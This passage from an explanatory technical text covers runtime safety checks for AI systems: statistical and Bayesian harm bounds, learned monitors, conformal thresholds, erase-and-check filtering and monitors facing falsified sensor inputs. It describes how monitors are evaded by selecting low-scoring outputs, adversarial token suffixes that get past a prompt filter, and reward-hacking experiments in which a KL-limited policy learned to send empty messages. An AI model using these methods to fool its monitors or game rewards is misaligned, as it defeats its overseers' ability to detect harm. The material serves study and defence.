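The post office can't use a bound for one prompt to judge how the chatbot behaves on others. Wadhwa and colleagues extend their results to a large collection of prompts by drawing 300 at random, using BEAVER to count how many are provably risky, and applying Clopper–Pearson to the count. For a privacy collection, a prompt is risky if more than 10% of a model's replies to it reveal an email address from a leaked set. They conclude with 95% confidence, for each of their five models, that at least 42% of the prompts in that collection are risky.

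BEAVER's result for each prompt is certain, and the 95% covers only the randomness in which prompts were drawn from the collection. The collection combines requests with instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the 42% is not an estimate of what ordinary customers would experience. An attacker would pick the worst prompt available instead of drawing one at random.

The same kind of average can replace certificates that take too long to compute. Suppose the post office's sorting machine uses a large network, and only a slow verifier that runs overnight can prove the network's robustness. During the day, the machine could approve any answer whose margin is above a threshold, without a proof. The margin then serves as a *proxy certificate*, and the threshold has to be chosen using data.

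To set the threshold, the post office runs the slow verifier on past envelopes until it has found 999 that are not robust. It sorts these by margin and uses the tenth-largest. If a new non-robust envelope is like the others, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,000. The machine approves it only if its margin is above the threshold, which puts it in the top ten, so the probability of wrongly approving it is at most 1%.

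The "equally likely" step requires exchangeability, meaning that the 1,000 envelopes would be just as probable in any other order. This is weaker than independence, but it fails whenever the new envelope differs systematically from the old ones. A replacement camera, a seasonal change in handwriting or an update to the network would break it. So would someone deliberately looking for fragile envelopes with large margins, since the threshold lets these through.

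Even with exchangeable envelopes, the 1% is an average over the possible samples of past envelopes used to set the threshold and over kinds of envelope. About one such sample in 20 would give a threshold with an actual false-approval rate above 1.6%. The rate could also be 20% for one rare style of handwriting and well below 1% for the rest. The post office has therefore replaced a guarantee for each envelope with one about its long-run losses. That may be reasonable for faded ink, but it doesn't protect against tampering.

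Researchers have combined conformal prediction, which produces such calibrated thresholds, with runtime monitors for moving systems. Cao and colleagues object that these monitors guarantee only averages or long-run rates and so can't limit false alarms over a whole episode.

### Harm under theories that might be true

A system that considers an action nobody has tried has no record of similar actions to count. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a bound for this case, meant for a runtime check that rejects dangerous actions. The probability is now spread over theories of how the world works. The bound needs four premises:

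1. The operator has a list of theories, one of which is true.
2. Each theory gives a probability for every possible observation, and for harm from every possible action.
3. Before any observations, the operator gives each theory a prior probability above zero.
4. As observations arrive, the operator updates these by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each theory's probability by the probability it gave to what happened and then rescales so that the total is one.

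The aim is to bound the probability of harm under the true theory without knowing which theory that is. Suppose there are three:

| Theory | Prior | After the observations | Harm from the action | Product of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.09 | 20% | 0.018 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.01 | 90% | 0.009 |

The products add up to about 2.8%, which is the average probability of harm over the theories. This average is sensible for setting betting odds, but it does not bound the true risk, which is 20% if theory B is true and 90% if theory C is true.

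A more cautious choice is the harm predicted by the theory with the largest product of probability and harm, here B's 20%. This is a valid bound if the true theory has become the most probable one. The chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's, so if the chosen theory is no more probable than the true one, it must predict at least as much harm. With independent observations of the same kind, the true theory eventually becomes the most probable, provided that the others make different predictions. Nobody can tell from the data alone whether that has happened yet.

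Bengio and colleagues also treat observations that depend on each other, as when a system's own actions affect what it sees. They again use Ville's inequality, which applies because the reciprocal of the true theory's current probability does not grow on average, whatever the other theories predict. The chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ times its prior is therefore at most δ.

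The operator can therefore treat a theory as plausible if its current probability is at least δ times its prior, and take the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory predicts. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, this value is an upper bound on the true risk at all times simultaneously. For δ = 5%, theory C is kept because its current probability, 0.01, is more than 5% of its prior, 0.1, and the bound is 90%. For δ = 20%, C is excluded and the bound falls to 20%, but the operator accepts a chance of up to 20% that the true theory is excluded at some point.

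The bound is very conservative. Although Theory A has a probability of 90% and predicts almost no harm, a theory with a probability of 1% determines the outcome at δ = 5%. A long list of theories will usually include an odd one in which an ordinary action is disastrous, and the check will block the action until the evidence rules that theory out.

The operator has to estimate all these probabilities, because any list of theories rich enough to contain the true one is far too long for exact calculation. A trained network would have to approximate the updated probabilities and search for the most alarming plausible theory. If the network gives the true theory too low a probability, or misses it in the search, the proof no longer applies and the bound can be too low. A system that looks for actions that pass the check would tend to find the actions for which the bound is too low.

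The bound can still hold if the errors in the estimated probabilities have a known limit. If the estimates are never more than ten times too low, the operator can keep every theory whose estimate is at least a tenth of the usual threshold, and the true theory will stay on the list as it would with exact probabilities. This makes the list of plausible theories longer and leads to more refusals. But the factor of ten has to be a sound bound, like the limit on the float64 run's error in Murray's hybrid method, and training a network to approximate probabilities does not provide one. Bengio and colleagues present their results as theory and leave open how to turn them into a practical check.

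The first premise is harder to repair. If no theory on the list is true, even exact calculation gives no guarantee, and updating may assign high probability to a theory that fits past observations but mispredicts the outcome of the new action.

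## Learned monitors and how they differ from measured bounds

Many runtime checks of language models use a learned monitor instead of computing a bound. The monitor is a model trained on labelled examples to score prompts or replies for unacceptable content, and the service blocks anything that scores above a threshold. It can recognise tax fraud, for example, in wordings that nobody listed in advance, and it needs neither a reference model nor token probabilities. Developers usually report its quality as an error rate, such as a 1% miss rate on harmful replies.

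### Selecting by the score

Suppose the post office tests a monitor on 10,000 replies that explain tax fraud, and the monitor flags 9,900 of them. The miss rate of 1% applies to those replies and, apart from sampling error, to others drawn in the same way. Now somebody generates 500 new fraudulent replies and keeps the one with the lowest score. If the monitor's errors are independent, the probability that at least one of the 500 gets through is

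1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

The monitor still misses 1% of the candidates on average, but it misses 99.3% of the published replies if each one is the lowest-scoring of 500 candidates.

An error rate is an average over some distribution of examples. Selecting replies by their score changes that distribution, as does training a model to get lower scores. Both tend to make the monitor's mistakes more common among the replies that remain, and the old error rate then gives no information about those replies. This is gaming, in which the score falls but the harm does not. It can happen without bad intentions, such as when a developer tries many versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the fewest alarms.

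Real errors are not independent. If the 500 replies are almost identical, the monitor may catch them all. But an attacker who finds a text the monitor misses can usually reuse it, because most monitors give the same text the same score every time.

Repetition also weakens a sound bound, but by a known amount. Suppose the chatbot's reply to any prompt is harmful with probability at most p, whatever happened earlier. The probability of at least one harmful reply in 500 tries is then at most 500p, even if an attacker reads each reply before writing the next prompt. For p = 10⁻⁹, this is one in two million. For p = 1%, 500p is greater than 1 and the bound is vacuous, so a sound bound must be small to be useful over many tries. Its advantage is that it also holds for prompts an attacker selects.

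### Evidence from reward models

Researchers have studied gaming mostly with reward models, which learn to score how good a reply is. Selecting for a high reward has the same effect as selecting for a low harm score. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who built a "real" reward function and a simpler proxy that closely agreed with it on a model's ordinary outputs. As they optimised the proxy, the real reward rose and then fell, roughly following a parabola.

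In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured the effect of selection alone. A language model with three billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model picked the one with the highest score. Adding candidates makes it more likely that at least one is correct, but accuracy rose only at first and then fell. It dropped from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and almost to zero on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning problems.

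| Test | Reward model, best number of candidates | Reward model, 512 candidates | Reward model with penalty, 512 candidates | Penalty alone, 512 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

Yu and colleagues attribute the fall to the reward model's training. It scores typical answers reasonably, but a larger pool contains more unusual answers, and some of these get high scores for superficial reasons such as formatting. Their remedy, shown in the last two columns, is to train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers, and to subtract a penalty from an answer's score when the prediction is poor.

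The penalty works well even on the two tests not used to train it, where selecting by the penalty alone was better than selecting by the penalised reward. Yu and colleagues do not prove that the penalised score is a sound lower bound, meaning one that never exceeds an answer's true quality. They prove an advantage only in a simplified linear setting, and the penalty is itself a learned score. Their experiments select among ordinary samples, so they don't show what would happen if someone trained a model to get a low penalty.

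OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When the reference is learned too

VALID's guide model is a trained network, like a learned monitor, but the bound measured with it holds even if it learned its subject badly. In the inequality P(E) ≤ 2ᵏ · Q(E), Q(E) is the probability that the guide model actually gives to E, whether or not that probability is accurate. Poor training can make the bound loose or refusals frequent, but it can't make the inequality false.

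The inequality does not extend to the people whose texts the reference learned from. Suppose a clerk never promises customers a refund. A network trained on her letters promises one in 0.1% of replies and otherwise matches her exactly. The KL divergence of the clerk from the network, which training is meant to reduce, is only 0.0014 bits. A chatbot with a max divergence of 5 bits from the network may promise a refund in 3.2% of replies, which makes its divergence from the clerk infinite because she never promises one.

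Cohen and colleagues prove the same point for KL divergence. A chatbot and a trusted person can each have a small divergence from a network even when the chatbot's divergence from the person is infinite. Training strongly penalises the network for giving too little probability to what the person does, but hardly penalises it for giving a little probability to things the person would never do.

A further theorem concerns an idealised learner that considers every computable model of the trusted person and favours short programs. When something simple but unprecedented happens, the learner assigns a modest probability to the person reacting in some simple way, because its training data can't rule that reaction out. An agent that maximises a reward could wait for such an event and then switch to a strategy with almost the highest possible reward, adding only a little KL divergence. More training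 data barely increases that amount.

Because real networks differ from this learner, Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment. The language model Mixtral played a student in a conversation, and they trained a second policy, based on Mixtral, to play the teacher. The teacher was rewarded when a small learned classifier rated the student's replies as positive. The teacher policy was designed to keep its KL divergence from the original Mixtral over the whole conversation below a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

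With 20 nats, the trained teacher settled into sending empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which the classifier rated as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. With 10 nats, the teacher did this less consistently. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's transcripts to the 10-nat teacher's in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat teacher's in 89%.

The divergence stayed within its limit throughout, but the limit allowed larger changes in behaviour than one might expect. Ten nats are enough to make certain any behaviour that has a probability of 1 in 22,026 under the original model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the trained policy was further from real teachers than from the network that imitates them.

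A reference can also be built to support a claim about the trusted person. Cohen and colleagues propose giving each action the lowest probability that any still plausible model of the person gives it. If the true model is among the plausible ones, this reference never gives an action more probability than the person would, so a limit on divergence from the reference also limits divergence from the person. The Bayesian harm bound uses a similar list of plausible theories.

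The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the system must ask for help with probability equal to the shortfall. Cohen and colleagues prove that these requests become rare over time, but nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference for a large model. With an ordinary learned reference, the measured guarantee therefore holds only relative to that reference, and the reference's own risk still needs a separate bound.

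### When the measured quantity isn't harm

A bound on a quantity is useful only if the quantity has a known connection to harm. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), the quantity is the average score that a detector gives to the items an online platform recommends, and a regulator sets a limit on it. The platform can often show the same item with a different caption, thumbnail or wording, and some versions score lower than others.

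Suppose one wording of a harmful post scores 0.85, an equivalent wording scores 0.10, and the limit is 0.20. A platform that showed only the second wording would pass the audit even if all its recommendations were harmful. To prevent this, Burnat and Davidson group equivalent versions and give every version the highest score in its group. Both wordings then score 0.85, so switching between them doesn't change the score.

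This also lets the average score limit the share of recommendations that are harmful. If every harmful group scores at least 0.85, then harmful recommendations contribute at least 0.85 times their share to the average. An average of at most 0.20 therefore limits their share to 0.20/0.85, or about 24%. With the original scores, the divisor would be 0.10 and the limit would be 200%, which rules nothing out. The drawback is that a harmless group gets a high score if the detector wrongly scores any of its versions high.

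The guarantee holds for every mix of recommendations the platform might choose, but only among the versions the regulator has listed. It also assumes that the regulator grouped and labelled them correctly. Burnat and Davidson allow for errors by adding a term to the bound:

share of harmful recommendations ≤ (average score)/α + η.

Here α is the lowest score of any group labelled harmful, and η limits the share of recommendations whose labels are wrong. An average error rate can't serve as η, because if reviewers mislabel 2% of the versions, the platform could recommend only those, and all of its recommendations would then have wrong labels. Selecting a monitor's misses is the same problem, except that here the errors are in the labels rather than the detector.

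The inequality about the measured quantity still holds despite this objection. Linking that quantity to harm requires separate evidence, and an average collected before selection began is not enough.

### When the inputs are corrupted

A calculation can be sound and still start from false numbers. If a vendor reports made-up token probabilities, the likelihood ratio computed from them gives no protection. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) shows when a check can still work with some false inputs.

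A learned controller shifts load between cells in a mobile radio network. A monitor switches control to a simpler, verified fallback when the load leaves a permitted range. Some of the monitor's measurements come from customers' handsets, which an attacker may control, and others from counters inside the base stations.

Suppose a load must stay below 1, and two sensors report 0.2 and 1.2. If either sensor could be false, the load may be safe or unsafe, and more computation cannot determine which. A third accurate sensor resolves this if at most one of the three is false, because the two accurate sensors will agree. In general, to tolerate q false channels, the monitor needs enough channels to determine the state after losing any 2q of them. With three sensors and q = 1, losing any two leaves one, which is enough.

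The number is 2q because the monitor can't identify which channels are false. If a safe state and an unsafe state differ only in their readings on 2q channels, an attacker who controls q of those channels can make their readings match the other state. The full set of readings then fits either state with exactly q false channels.

Al-Eryani proves that this condition is sufficient, and that it is also necessary if the attacker can drive the network into the hidden state. The proof assumes a linear model, noiseless readings and a monitor that intervenes only once the load has actually left the permitted range. The monitor needs to determine only what matters for safety. In a simulated ring of six cells with eight channels, it can tolerate one false channel if it must protect every cell, but three if only the total load matters.

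Below this threshold, a monitor can no longer evaluate the switching rule "hand over when the load leaves the permitted range", because several loads fit the readings. Al-Eryani simulated an attack on two channels against monitors that handle this differently. One monitor acted on a single load that fitted the readings, and the attacker could influence which load that was. The true load deviation reached 52.9 against a limit of 1, and the monitor never raised an alarm.

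Another monitor considered every load consistent with the readings and switched away from the learned controller as soon as any of those loads was outside the permitted range. It switched at step 13, and the deviation never exceeded 0.58. This monitor also uses sound over-approximation. If at most two channels are false, the set of possible loads contains the true one, so a decision to leave the learned controller running can be trusted.

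An attacker who can push the load far enough in the hidden direction can still trigger false alarms that force the fallback at will, and no monitor that reads the same channels can prevent this. Noise adds more false alarms. If the noise has a known limit, the cautious monitor remains safe, but it may interrupt the controller needlessly when the noise is large compared with the gap between normal loads and the alarm threshold.

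Trusted inputs help far more than additional untrusted ones. The simulated monitor can tolerate false readings on all six handset channels when it has three base-station counters that handsets can't falsify, but on only one channel when it has two. By the same reasoning, Al-Eryani concludes that a monitor that reads only the messages of the agents it supervises can't tolerate any false channel, because those agents control all its inputs.

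For a language model service, running the models on one's own machines is the equivalent of having a trusted counter. An operator who computes both probabilities knows that the likelihood ratio is real, but one who buys either probability from a vendor has to trust that vendor. Without trusted inputs, the only part of a measured guarantee that can still hold is that a pass is reliable, and this requires the operator to know a limit on how much of the input is false and to accept more false alarms.

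### Erase-and-check

A learned monitor's weakness comes from using its average error rate where a guarantee is needed, not from learning itself. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) build a partial guarantee around an ordinary learned filter. They trained one such filter, a small language model called DistilBERT, to classify prompts as harmful or safe. It flagged all 120 harmful test prompts, but none of them after an automated attack added twelve tokens to the end of each.

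Erase-and-check runs the filter on the prompt as received, then on the prompt with its last token erased, its last two erased, and so on up to d tokens. It flags the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

To prove this, suppose an attacker adds m tokens to the end of a harmful prompt P, where m is at most d. One of the versions has exactly those tokens erased, so it is P. If the filter flags P, the procedure flags the altered prompt. The procedure's detection rate on altered prompts is therefore at least the filter's detection rate on the originals. If the filter's answers are partly random, the procedure flags the altered prompt with at least the probability that the filter flags P.

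For example, suppose an attacker adds three nonsense words to the end of the prompt "Explain how to hide income". Removing the last three words gives the original request, whichever words the attacker chose. The guaranteed rate can be found without running an attack. On the test prompts, it is 100% for DistilBERT and 92% for a second filter that asks the language model Llama 2 whether a prompt is harmful.

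To cover other additions, the procedure must check more versions of the prompt. For a block of up to d tokens inserted anywhere, it erases each block of up to d tokens in turn. For scattered tokens, it erases each combination of up to d tokens. A 14-token prompt, about the average length of the safe test prompts, has 6,476 versions with up to six tokens erased. The table shows how much computation DistilBERT needs for 120 safe prompts.

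| Additions covered | Safe prompts wrongly flagged | Average time per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One block of up to 10 tokens | 1.7% | 0.28 seconds |
| One block of up to 30 tokens | 1.7% | 0.30 seconds |
| Up to 2 scattered tokens | 0% | 0.32 seconds |
| Up to 4 scattered tokens | 0% | 4.59 seconds |
| Up to 6 scattered tokens | 0.8% | 28.11 seconds |

One flag is enough to raise an alarm, so each additional version increases the chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged each version with a probability of 1%, independently, then 19% of safe prompts would raise an alarm when d is 20 and all additions are at the end. With Llama 2, the actual rate was about 3%. Errors on overlapping versions of one prompt are unlikely to be independent, which helps keep the rate down. Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT to pass shortened versions of safe prompts. Llama 2 had no such training,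 and its false alarms rose faster than DistilBERT's as the number of versions grew.

Checking fewer versions saves time but weakens the guarantee. When the added tokens are at the end of the prompt, Kumar and colleagues found that checking a random 30% of the erased versions caught more than 90% of the prompts altered by their attack. But the random selection includes the original prompt only 30% of the time, so by the same argument the guaranteed detection rate is only about 30%. The other detections depend on the filter also flagging versions that still contain some added tokens or have lost part of the request, and a better attack might prevent that.

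The guarantee covers an attacker's additions to a prompt, but not the choice of prompt. DistilBERT detected all 120 prompts, which supports a true detection rate of at least 97.5%, with 95% confidence, for prompts drawn from the same collection. But an attacker can reword a request until the filter misses it, and erase-and-check is then not guaranteed to detect it. The guarantee also doesn't cover replaced or deleted tokens. The smoothed detectors of Chen and colleagues cover replacements, but not additions.

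### Checking a learned certificate in use

Erase-and-check relies on the filter being right about P. When a property has an exact definition, a verifier can remove that reliance by checking what the network learned. Henzinger and colleagues do this for networks that certify moving systems, using the monitor described earlier, which looks a short time ahead.

The certificate is a barrier function B, which is at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. B must also satisfy a condition on the system's motion that keeps it from falling below zero. If these conditions hold, the system can't reach an unsafe state. A neural network computes B, so the conditions may fail in states that training did not cover.

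Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulation of one satellite approaching another, using three coordinates for position and three for velocity. The monitor needs limits on how much thrust the controller can apply, but not access to the controller. At each step, it computes the region the satellite could reach within a short horizon. If that region contains no unsafe state, the satellite is safe for the whole horizon, even if B is wrong.

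If the region does contain an unsafe state, the monitor looks for the boundary where B is zero. Because B is a ReLU network, it is linear on each piece of the state space where the same neurons are active. Within each piece, the conditions become linear inequalities that a solver can check quickly. The monitor checks the pieces on the boundary that overlap the region and warns if any fails.

If the monitor observes the satellite every 0.1 seconds, a check that starts at one observation must finish before the next, and its verdict must then hold until the observation after that. Each check must therefore cover h + 0.2 seconds to guarantee safety h seconds ahead at all times.

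Verifying B over the whole space took 50 seconds for a network with two layers of eight neurons and about four minutes for one with four such layers. Both passed. For a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, the verifier had reached no result after two hours. A network with 16 such layers failed within seconds. Henzinger and colleagues then ran the monitor on 323 simulated approaches. It gave no warnings for the two networks that had passed. For the other two, the number of approaches with a warning grew with the horizon:

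| Network | 4 seconds | 8 seconds | 12 seconds | 16 seconds | 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 5 | 26 | 63 | 113 | 164 |
| 16 layers | 5 | 31 | 68 | 124 | 181 |

(For the eight-layer network, the published results with and without warnings add up to only 306 approaches at 20 seconds, so 17 are unaccounted for.)

The monitor found faults in a certificate that the full verification could not settle in two hours, but the counts don't show how many of these approaches would have become unsafe. With a short horizon, an incorrect certificate can still be good enough for the part of the space the satellite visits. A longer horizon gives the satellite more time to react but enlarges the region, which then includes more faulty pieces that the satellite may never reach.

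Henzinger and colleagues suggest adding the faults that the monitor finds to the training data and retraining B. With a learned monitor, this could teach the network to exploit the monitor's mistakes. If the assumed equations of motion and thrust limits are right, a sound verifier doesn't pass a faulty piece, so training B to pass the verifier can only succeed by making B correct on the pieces checked.

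The checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within the 0.1 seconds available. But the proof requires every check to finish in time, which an average can't show. Henzinger and colleagues warn that checks may take longer near the boundary, where there are more pieces to verify. If the satellite is already very close to the boundary, even a timely warning may leave the fallback too little time to act.
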